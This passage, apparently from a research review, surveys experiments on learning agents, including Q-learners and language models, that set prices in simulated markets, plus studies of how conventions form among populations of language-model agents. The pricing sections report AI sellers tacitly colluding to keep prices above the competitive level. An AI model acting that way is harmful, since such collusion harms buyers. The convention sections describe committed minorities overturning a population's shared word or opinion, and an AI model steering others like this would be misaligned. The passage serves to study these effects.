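- They calculated the best possible plan for each seller against its own frozen partner. It would have raised profits by 17.5 percent on average, and in only one pair could neither seller gain.
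- They wrote punishment rules by hand and fitted them into the same table, so the table was large enough to hold them.

The second result seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that in about half of their sessions each seller was already making its best reply at the prices the pair actually charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only one departure at a time, whereas theirs allows a series. Their sellers also trained under a different stopping rule. Five pairs trained under the original rule could still gain 10.4 percent, but this is a small sample.

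The two groups therefore agree that a single price cut is usually unprofitable. A single attractor determines only where prices end up, so it does not explain why they first fall so far. But if the fall is a punishment, the sellers punish generosity too. Such a rule can be part of an equilibrium, but the profits available from a better plan suggest that most of these pairs are not in one. If so, the seed determines which of several outcomes learning settles on, and many of those outcomes are not equilibria of the game.

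Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, trained sellers in groups of four. Each seller either kept the same rival throughout or got a new one from the group after each episode, which lasted 50 rounds on average. In half of the runs, sellers could not see their rival's prices, so they could not punish a price cut. Keeping the same rival raised the profit gain, averaged over training, by 27 percentage points. Even with hidden prices, the profit gain was 53 percent for fixed pairs and 23 percent for changing ones.

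Prices can therefore rise without threats. In 80 percent of the starting situations tested for fixed pairs with hidden prices, a price cut would have raised the seller's profit immediately and met no response. One possible cause is that paired sellers learn from the same rounds. When one tries a high price, the other earns more at its current price, and both sellers' estimates rise together. Arslan and colleagues found only partial support for this explanation. Where prices were visible, their test for punishment was inconclusive, and between a third and a half of the apparent punishment was how a seller would act if it simply made the best reply to each new price.

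### High prices that survive a new rival

Eschenbaum and colleagues made prices carry over to new rivals by letting each seller see only its own last price. When they froze these sellers and rematched them, the profit gain was almost the same as in training at every cost level. The gain was high only at the higher cost levels, however, and it fell when the sellers kept learning.

The prices persist because a frozen seller of this kind goes through the same sequence of prices whoever its rival is. A hare hunter is robust in the same way, but this seller's profit is not safe, because a rival can undercut it without provoking a response. Arslan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When frozen sellers faced a rival they had not trained with, the profit gain fell by 33 percentage points if the sellers could see each other's prices and by only 2 if they could not.

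Training with several rivals gave limited protection at best. In a simpler version of the experiment, sellers were matched with rivals from separate runs. Those that had trained with changing rivals lost 18 points and those that had trained with a single rival lost 28, a difference that could be due to chance.

If simple designs carry over to new rivals, firms could train their programs separately and still end up with high prices, as long as they agreed on the design. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should look for coordination when firms choose their designs. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, asked whether firms would choose such designs without coordinating. In their model, each of two designers picks a learning rate, a rate of random exploration and a weight on future profits, with ten options for each.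 The researchers simulated all one million combinations of the two designers' choices in a market with seven prices.

Only one combination of settings was an equilibrium between the designers, and it produced noisy prices slightly above the competitive level. To earn higher profits, the designers would have had to choose their settings jointly. But each designer had to keep a constant exploration rate throughout the run, whereas Calvano and colleagues' sellers explored less over time. The model therefore doesn't directly test whether competing firms would adopt the settings that produced an 85 percent profit gain.

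It is also unclear how many firms use programs like these. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) note in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

### Language models as sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, put language models into the same market without training them for it. They mainly used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each round, the model received up to 100 rounds of its own prices, sales and profits, its rival's past prices, and the plan it had written in the previous round. It was not told how demand depended on price. The prompt also set how much weight the model should give future profits, and Keppo and colleagues call a model patient if that weight was high.

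Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the two prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds. The last column shows the average prices converted to the index that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used.

| Pairing | Average price | Above the competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Two short-sighted models | 1.47 | 0% | 0.00 |
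| Patient and short-sighted model | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Only one model sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Patient model and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | 0.07 |
| Patient model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | 0.24 |
| Patient 32-billion and 14-billion models | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |

The two patient models settled after about 195 rounds. The larger and smaller models reached nearly the same price but took about 458 rounds, with the larger one apparently leading and the smaller one following. Both belong to the same model family, so this result is weak evidence about models from different developers.

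Pairs that included a Q-learner never settled. For these pairs, the table reports the lower of the two prices in the last round, which makes them look somewhat more competitive than an average would. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. A simpler explanation for the frozen Q-learner is that it had trained with another Q-learner, and sellers trained this way charge low prices with almost any new rival, including another Q-learner trained the same way. The other Q-learner could adapt, but it had at most 1,000 rounds, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso estimate that Calvano and colleagues' rematched sellers needed tens of thousands.

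High prices also do not always indicate successful coordination. In a smaller check with five runs per condition, two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. At that price, the profit gain is only about 14 percent, because so many customers buy nothing. When the prompt told the same models to avoid collusion, they charged about 1.04, barely more than the cost of the product.

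The effect of changing rivals seems to depend on the language model, though the evidence comes from a single prompt. Arslan and colleagues tested small models without showing them their rival's price. The profit gain of Qwen2.5 7B was 38 percentage points higher with a constant rival than with a new one every round, mostly because it charged much less when its rivals kept changing. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B charged high prices in both cases.

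### How long buyers benefit from a change of rival

Frozen Q-learners that meet for the first time charge close to competitive prices, so pairing them with new rivals protects buyers, though this can end if the sellers keep learning. According to Bichler and colleagues, the average product price on Amazon reportedly changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that rate, 30,000 rounds of relearning would take about seven months.

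The sellers may have relearned quickly because Calvano and colleagues removed random picks after rematching. In the original sessions, prices could settle only once those picks had almost stopped. The speed of relearning therefore doesn't show that the sellers kept something useful from their earlier training. A comparison with untrained sellers that also make no random picks would show how much of the speed comes from experience.

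A platform that decides which sellers compete could try to give them new rivals before they adapt to their current ones. In Arslan and colleagues' simpler version, a one-in-four chance of a new rival after each episode lowered profits as much as a change every time. But the lasting benefit depended on whether sellers could see prices. After a million rounds, the profit gain of fixed pairs exceeded that of changing pairs by 77 percentage points when prices were hidden, but by only 22 points when they were visible. In the main experiment with visible prices, the difference at the end of training was too small to distinguish from zero. Online shops usually display their prices, so rotating rivals there may do little more than delay the rise in profits.

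## How conventions form in populations of language models

The Q-learning sellers updated their tables as they played, but language models can settle on a convention without any change to their weights, by using the record of recent encounters in each agent's prompt.

### The naming game

Most of these experiments use the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a name without any central coordination. Each encounter has four steps:

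1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent gets a prompt with the rules, the available names and a record of its last few encounters.
3. Both agents choose a name at the same time. If the names match, each gains 100 points. Otherwise each loses 50.
4. Each agent adds the encounter to its memory and drops the oldest one if the memory is full.

Every name has the same payoff, so a population that agrees on any one of them is at an equilibrium. Players get no reward for agreement across the whole population, and in the first of these experiments the prompt mentioned only one other player.

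Suppose four agents, A to D, can each choose the name Q or M. In this simplified version, an agent picks the name its past partners chose most often. If there is a tie, it picks the name its latest partner chose. An agent with no memory picks at random.

| Encounter | Choices | Result | What A, B, C and D would choose next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meets B | Q, M | Fail | M, Q, –, – |
| C meets D | M, M | Match | M, Q, M, M |
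| B meets C | Q, M | Fail | M, M, Q, M |
| A meets D | M, M | Match | M, M, Q, M |
| C meets D | Q, M | Fail | M, M, M, M |

From then on, every encounter succeeds. If C and D had both happened to pick Q when they first met, and the agents had then met in the same order, all four would have ended up using Q.

Real language models don't follow the rule exactly, but it is a reasonable approximation. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, compared two simple models of how agents choose. The model based on what partners had recently chosen fitted the agents' choices better than the model based on which names had earned the agent most.

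### From ten names to one

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 agents, ten letters as possible names and a memory of five encounters. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three 70-billion-parameter models from Meta: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Every population consisted of copies of one model.

At first several letters were about equally popular, then one pulled ahead and took over. For every model except Llama 2, the oldest, this took no more than 15 population rounds. A population round has as many encounters as there are agents, so by round 15 each agent had taken part in about 30. Llama 3 populations also reached agreement with 200 agents, and with all 26 letters to choose from.

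### Collective bias

The ten letters were equally good, but populations settled on some much more often than others, partly because agents were more likely to pick certain letters before they had any memory. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, for example, they mostly picked A at first, and their populations settled on A.

In a test with only the letters Q and M, agents with empty memories chose each letter about half the time, whichever model they used. Yet the population settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this "collective bias" because it appears in the population but not in an agent's first choice.

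To find where the preference for M came from, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 agents particular histories and recorded what they chose next. After one encounter, agents treated the two letters alike, nearly always keeping a letter that had matched their partner's and switching if it had not. After two encounters, they no longer treated the letters alike. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, next chose M 84.8 percent of the time. With the letters swapped throughout the history, it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, agents chose M 56.3 percent of the time by their third encounter. Each extra choice of M made M more likely to match, so its lead grew.

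The bias is therefore present in a single agent, but it appears only when the prompt includes some history. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions does not seem to be the cause. Llama 3.1 without that fine-tuning chose about equally between two random strings at first, but by the second encounter it chose one of them 63 percent of the time.

### Telling bias from chance

A name can become the convention because the model is biased toward it, because it gains an early lead by chance, or because a committed minority later promotes it. Only the chance lead makes the outcome path dependent. Researchers can distinguish these causes by repeating runs if they control the names and the order in which the prompt lists them.

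Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list of names for each agent at every encounter, so a preference for the first item cannot explain why M kept winning. If the same name still wins every run, the model is biased towards it, but if the winner varies, chance plays a part. Both happened with Llama 3, whose populations chose M over Q in all 40 runs but F over J in only 24. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 about 27 percent of the time. It would give one at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 split between Q and M about 8 percent of the time, so Claude populations may have had no bias between those two names.

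Replacing the letters with meaningless strings does not remove the problem, because populations of Llama 3 agents still favoured one random six-character string over another when the agents had chosen the two about equally at first. A stronger test would be to replay the early encounters of a run with the two names swapped. The winning name should change if chance decided the original run, but stay the same if the model's bias did. The mirrored histories of the Llama 3.1 agents are a version of this test for single choices, and researchers could extend it to whole populations.

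The distinction affects how often separate populations will match when they meet. If a population of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ends on M with probability 0.65, two such populations end on the same letter with probability 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55 percent. Two populations of Llama 3.1 agents would nearly always end on the same letter. As with the levers, an initial failure to match would suggest different conventions rather than brittleness.

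### Population size and starting point

Chance matters less in larger populations. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), using Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 possible memories, so the researchers recorded each model's choice probabilities for every memory and simulated populations from these tables without querying the models again.

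In small populations, a word that got ahead by luck in the first few encounters usually won. In larger populations, early luck averaged out and the model's bias increasingly determined the winner. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o runs that ended on the favoured word rose from 63 percent in the smallest populations shown to 72, 98 and 100 percent in successively larger ones. The population size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also found, in a version of the game without rewards, that chance drift was weaker in larger populations.

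A population can favour a different word from the one its agents individually prefer at first. With "straight" and "gay" as the two words, Llama agents with empty memories preferred "straight", but populations of six or more tended to end on "gay". Populations of different models can also favour different words. Given "her" and "his", Phi-4 and QwQ populations tended towards "her", and GPT-4o and Llama populations towards "his", although all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. Larger populations make copies of one model more likely to agree, but they would also make this disagreement between models more reliable.

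In a very large population, the starting point can affect which word agents agree on even when chance does not. For some combinations of model and words, agreement on either word is stable. Agents that start with empty memories always converge on the same word, but a population that already uses the other word may keep it.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting point of populations of 50 agents, each holding one of two opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw the others' current opinions and stated its own again. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing.

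For one pair of opinions about gender, populations of Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided always ended up supporting the first opinion. When 30 percent held it at the start, some runs ended with the first opinion and others with the second. When 10 percent did, nearly every run ended with the second. Chance therefore mattered mainly near the boundary between the two basins of attraction. For the pair "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", populations ended up supporting renewable energy from every starting point.

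A single formula fitted nearly all the combinations of nine models and 100 opinion pairs. Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. The probability that an agent states the first opinion is

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and h measures their bias. In a large population, opinion can settle only where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If β is at most 1, there is only one such point. At β = 2, there are two stable outcomes as long as h lies between about −0.27 and 0.27. For example, if h is 0.1, a population goes to the first opinion when more than about 40 percent hold it at the start, and to the second when fewer do. With h = 0, this is the same equation as the one for two levers with an entropy reward.

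More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs had two stable outcomes for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 percent for the Gemini model tested and 30 percent for ChatGPT.

### Committed minorities

Researchers test how firmly a convention holds by adding committed agents, which always use another name. Unlike the random errors behind stochastic stability, these agents apply constant pressure in one direction. Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on Q or M and looked for the smallest committed group that could overturn that agreement.

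| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of 25 percent. Language models have no single threshold, because it depends on how much the model favours the existing name. Claude populations had little or no bias and were equally easy to move in both directions. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, so a switch from Q to M in those populations would not be evidence that a minority had caused it. The numbers are rough because each condition had only ten runs, or three for Llama 3. For the other models, the switch had to happen within 30 population rounds, so a smaller group might succeed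 with more time.

The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention also depends on the competing name. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured this threshold for every pair among eight emotion words. In large simulated populations of a DeepSeek model, 3 percent of agents could move the rest from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63 percent. A convention that resists one rival can therefore be weak against another, and a minority can sometimes succeed more easily by first moving the population to an intermediate word. However, fewer than a tenth of the routes through one intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route.

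Timing can also change which word a population adopts. In one simulated Qwen population with three available words, replacing the existing word directly required a committed group of 17 percent. A group of 14 percent succeeded by promoting a third word for a while before switching to its real target. The population kept the original word if the group switched too early, and settled on the third word if the group switched too late.

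A convention can outlast the minority that imposed it. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary Gemma agents that supported the first of two opinions about gender. The ordinary agents switched to the second opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents left. No agent remembered the stubborn ones, but the current opinions of the others were enough to preserve the change. With a pair of opinions about energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The gender result is path dependent, but the researchers caused the switch deliberately, and the formula predicts roughly how many stubborn agents it takes.

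### Networks and memory

So far, any agent could meet any other. If agents meet only their neighbours, a population can divide into groups with different names. Suppose an agent has three neighbours, two using Q and one using M. Choosing Q earns it (100 + 100 − 50)/3 = 50 points per encounter on average, and choosing M earns 0, so it has no reason to give up Q, even if most of the population uses M.

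Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied how conventions form among 16 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with ten letters as the possible conventions. Every agent had exactly three neighbours, but the researchers arranged the links in eight ways. Four networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which they call centralised, had more clustering or longer paths. Agents remembered 2, 5 or 10 encounters. The researchers ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 encounters each.

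After about 200 encounters, half of the runs had three or fewer names left, but only a minority had a single name. The table shows how often agents matched at the end of a run and how long the number of names took to settle near its final level.

| Network | Encounters remembered | Matches at the end | Encounters before settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
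| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Agents with short memories in decentralised networks came closest to agreeing on one name. Longer memories left more names in use in both kinds of network, probably because agents kept responding to choices their neighbours had since abandoned. In centralised networks, longer memories made the population settle sooner, but into local conventions. Close neighbours kept reinforcing each other's choice of name, while agents that linked two neighbourhoods got conflicting evidence and matched less often than others in the same network.

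The researchers checked for bias with 2,000 prompts that contained no history, and the agents chose the ten letters about equally often. As the Llama 3.1 results show, this check does not rule out a bias that appears only once agents have memories. It also doesn't measure whether repeated runs ended on the same letters.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the recorded choice probabilities from the group-size study to simulate much larger populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Agents chose between two words and remembered five encounters. The researchers compared three sparse random networks with a population in which any two agents could meet. In one network every agent had four neighbours, in another nearly all had about four, and in the third a few hubs had far more links than the rest.

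Except for two word pairs with Llama, every run reached agreement on every network. Agreement usually took longer on sparse networks, up to twelve times as long, but local conventions eventually disappeared. Differences between the experiments may explain why splits lasted among 16 agents. The small networks had ten names instead of two, and some had clusters of agents that mostly met one another. Their runs also stopped after 100 population rounds, whereas the large populations had up to 100,000, so some of the splits might have disappeared with more time.

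In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs in every network. One exception was GPT-4o with "she" and "he". When all agents could meet, "she" won 95 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run in larger populations. When each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. A difference caused by luck should have faded as the population grew, but this one widened, so the network seems to have changed which word the model's bias favoured.

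A sparse network can even make agreement possible. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when any two of them could meet, but always did in the network where each had four neighbours. They again failed to agree when the simulation reshuffled the links before every encounter, so they needed to keep meeting the same neighbours.

Position in the network matters most for a committed minority. In the network with hubs, the median threshold for overturning a convention was 3 percent when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 percent when they were placed at random and 35 percent when they had the fewest links. For most models, a randomly placed minority also needed fewer agents in a sparse network than in a population where everyone could meet. Llama was an exception, since overturning the word it favoured took a median of 31 percent of agents when each agent had four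 neighbours, compared with 24 percent when everyone could meet.

### A donor game over generations

In the naming game, agents want the same thing. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied a mixed-motive game with three models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Each population had 12 copies of one model. It worked as follows:

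1. Each agent writes a strategy and receives 10 units of a resource.
2. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form pairs of one donor and one recipient. The donor gives up as much as it likes, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents take turns as donor and never meet the same partner again.
3. Before deciding, the donor sees what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what that earlier recipient had given before, and so on for up to three steps.
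4. The six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own versions, and the next generation begins.

All agents do better if everyone gives, but a single agent gains by keeping its resources unless others punish it by giving it less. Each model had five runs of ten generations. Giving declined in all five GPT-4o runs. In several Gemini runs, cooperation increased and then collapsed. Cooperation grew in three of the Claude runs and failed to develop in the other two.

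The Claude runs used the same model and the same prompts, so their different outcomes must have come from random choices. In the two runs where cooperation failed, agents gave an average of 44 and 47 percent of their resources in the first generation. In the three that succeeded, they gave 50, 53 and 54 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population ends up not cooperating if its early generosity falls below a threshold, which would resemble the tipping point in the stag hunt. But five runs are weak evidence for a threshold. Even if early generosity had no effect, the two failed runs would have had the two lowest figures one time in ten. Restarting several populations from each saved first generation would test the idea much better.

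The differences between models may come from a bias like the one in the naming game. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. If a model tends to revise strategies in one direction, giving can rise or fall over the generations even if selection has no effect. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem with the donor game and adds a comparison without selection to its own market experiment. Any change that also appears in that comparison cannot result from more successful strategies surviving.

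The models also responded differently when donors could spend their own resources to destroy some of a recipient's. More of the Claude runs improved substantially, while Gemini agents used the option in 14 percent of encounters and became much poorer.

### Copies of one model and familiar games

Nearly all these populations consist of copies of a single model, so they cannot show which convention a mixed population would reach. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of their agents' histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94 percent. Agreement on single choices was high, but small differences can accumulate over many encounters, as they did between Q and M.

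The tasks are also very simple. An agent picks one word from a short list or decides how much to give away, and it gets immediate feedback. Conventions for dividing a programming job, for example, would involve many linked choices and failures that are harder to notice.

The models may also know the naming game from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that if agents recognise the game, they may simply reproduce its known outcome. When they described the set-up to a model, the model identified it as a coordination game, recommended repeating a choice after a success and predicted rapid agreement.

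Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models thought they were playing with one partner. If each agent had kept the first name that worked, as the model recommended, different pairs would have become stuck on different names. An agent also can't tell from knowing the game which of several equally good names will win, and that knowledge doesn't explain why a small minority can overturn a name that everybody uses.

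The objection therefore weakens the claim that language models invent conventions without prior knowledge, but it does not explain how they select one. The collective bias may still come from training data, since a model's response to a history of Qs and Ms has to come from its training. If so, agents from two developers that train on similar text could favour the same names, although the developers can't rely on this, given the opposite results for "her" and "his".

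## Pairing language models from different developers

Hayler and colleagues paired language models from different developers in tasks simple enough to show why a pair fails. Their main task is the cat-and-dog game from the research on off-belief learning. Alice can signal the animal to Bob with a light, give up 5 points to show it to him, or end the game for 1 point. If Bob guesses the animal correctly, the pair earns 10 points, and if he guesses wrong, it loses 10. He can also take 0.5 points instead of guessing.

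Signalling with the light is worth 10 points if both players use the same convention, either "light on means cat" or "light on means dog". Revealing the animal is worth 5 points with any competent partner. If Alice thinks Bob will read her signal correctly with probability p, the expected value of signalling is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. That is more than 5 only if p is above 3/4, the same threshold as for hunting stag in the running example.

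### Two "natural" meanings for one light

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that neither meaning was inherently better and that revealing would guarantee 5 points. It tried for 10 anyway, on the grounds that turning a light on usually stands for the first option, cat. GPT-5.2 saw the light and concluded that the natural convention was "light on = dog". It never considered taking the 0.5 points, and the pair lost 10.

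Gemini 3 Pro used the same meaning consistently, so it did well with copies of itself but badly with other models, whose conventions conflicted with its own.

Many of the other failures had a different cause. When the researchers gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. Bob can't learn anything from a light that is always on, so if he guesses, he is right half the time, whichever developer's model plays him. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, which had no convention that could conflict with another model's, averaged −0.75 points and failed in 53 percent of games.

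Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played sensibly. When playing Alice, they almost always revealed the animal, and when playing Bob, they did not guess from the light alone.

Hayler and colleagues also tested whether a model could use its idea of what is natural when it knew its partner was a copy of itself. A model with a consistent idea should then earn 10 points, but most did worse. GPT-5.2 had revealed the animal about 75 percent of the time. When it knew its partner was a copy, it revealed the animal only about 5 percent of the time and otherwise turned the light on for either animal.

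### Choosing moves and writing programs

The researchers tested models in two forms. A text agent reads the rules and the record of play so far, then picks one move at a time. A code agent writes a program for both players before the game starts, and the program then plays without further input from the model. The researchers prompted both kinds of agent to aim for high scores with independently made partners.

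Text agents played nine tasks with copies of the same model. They also played the cat-and-dog game with other models. The table covers the pairs of copies. A game counts as a failure if its score is at or below a set threshold, which is 0 in the cat-and-dog game.

| Task | What the pair has to do | Grok 4.1 Fast: failures | GPT-5.2: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Signal or reveal an animal | 53% | 9% |
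| Repeated signalling | Signal the correct lever in each of ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| Repeated signalling, scrambled | The same, but Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card, with one best plan | 23% | 10% |
| Symmetric Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card, with two equally good plans | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long | 14% | 10% |
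| Narrow tunnel | Pass each other where only one fits at a time | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix game | Pick a row and a column that meet at a good cell | 34% | 22% |
| Scrambled levers | Pick the same lever, with the numbers shuffled for each player | 2% | 2% |

Code agents played the same tasks with partners that used the same model or a different one. The five models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The last column shows results after the researchers added a short text of coordination principles, discussed below.

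| Task | One program plays both roles | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models | Different models with shared principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Repeated signalling | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Repeated signalling, scrambled | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 43.7 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 6.55 |
| Symmetric Tiny Hanabi | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 7.10 |
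| Brittle bridge | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 | −93.4 |
| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 | −16.0 |
| Matrix game | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Scrambled levers | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

In the cat-and-dog game, programs written by different models averaged slightly below zero, although every program could have guaranteed 5 points by revealing. Mixed pairs also fell short in repeated signalling, where they averaged 25.5 points but could have earned 50 by revealing the correct lever in all ten rounds.

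Using the same model for both players helped a great deal in repeated signalling and made almost no difference in the matrix game or the tunnel. The same-model figures are rough because they come from only three pairs of programs per model. They also varied widely between models in the cat-and-dog game. Separate programs by Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 10 with each other. Those by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5 with each other and 1.2 with other models' programs, so two users of the same model cannot assume that their agents share a convention.

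In the tunnel, some of the conventions were direct opposites. A program by Claude Opus 4.5 made the player heading right wait, while one by GPT-5.2 gave that player priority. If Claude's program controls the player heading right and GPT-5.2's controls the other, both wait. With the roles reversed, both try to enter the narrow section and neither can move.

The bridge results are weaker evidence about conventions because some programs by Claude and DeepSeek planned badly. A collapse deducts 1,000 points, and these programs lost heavily even when they controlled both players. Pairing them with other programs therefore could not show whether their conventions were compatible.

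### Names and languages

Agents trained by Other-Play and similar methods learn from rewards alone, but a language model also reads the names of the options. Changing these names changed what models did, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Replacing "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light made the GPT models reveal the animal more often, but Qwen3-14B and OLMo less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B end the game early even more than the new colours had.

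Code agents often relied on order. Many listed "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they used the lit bulb to mean cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they used the unlit bulb to mean cat. Two programs could therefore both rely on order and still disagree. Alphabetical order is also unreliable across languages, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Names can also help programs coordinate. In symmetric Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal it by playing A or C. Both ways of matching letters to cards can earn 10 points, and a safe option earns 8. Nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, so mixed pairs averaged 9.53. A method that ignores names would have had to use the safe option and earn 8.

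The original version of the game has only one plan that always earns 10, which matches A with card 2 and C with card 1. The payoffs are therefore enough to identify the best plan, but only some programs followed them. Others followed alphabetical order, and mixed pairs averaged 6.48. Hayler and colleagues found the same split in a game where one lever paid slightly more (1.01) and another had a big red arrow next to it. Gemini 3 Pro's programs chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

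Shared habits of meaning helped most in the Hint-Guess game, where one player shows a card from their hand to indicate a target card in their partner's hand. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target, and the partner has to reason that a player who meant another card would have shown a hint more like that card. Text agents from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic played this game in mixed pairs. They won every game in three of the four types of situation and 92 percent of games in the fourth and hardest, which combined two kinds of inference. Programs did badly at it because they fell back on sorting the cards or counting positions.

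Human conventions help only if both models apply them. In a small version of Hanabi with a single life, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint of "1" to point out a new red 1 that GPT-5.2 could play. The hint also covered an older yellow 1, which was useless because the pair had already played a yellow 1. Many human players have a convention of hinting only at cards that will eventually be played. GPT-5.2 applied this convention, assumed that both cards were useful and played the older one first. The pair lost its only life and scored zero.

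### Newer models and more reasoning

Most of the models in these experiments now have successors, and Hayler and colleagues tested some of them in the cat-and-dog game. The table shows how often three of these models revealed the animal when playing Alice, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
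| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning could lower the scores of smaller models. Two copies of GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 points at low effort and 0.9 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often reached the false conclusion that a shared convention existed. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the differences between effort levels could be due to chance.

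The researchers also ran a small test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in all 16 pairings, with five games each. Pairs of different models averaged 2.9 points and pairs of the same model averaged 4.5, a difference that chance could easily produce in so few games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is possible only if it revealed the animal every time. Its predecessor had gambled on "light on means cat", so a partner that had learned to expect that signal would have gained nothing from that knowledge after the update.

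Stronger models may do better in more complex games. According to Hayler and colleagues, another team found that when different models played full Hanabi together, stronger models scored higher. The best averaged about 15 points, helped by extra software and a scoring rule that let pairs keep their points after losing all their lives. Experienced human players score over 20. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so these results show a trend among earlier models rather than how current ones perform.

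### Shared principles

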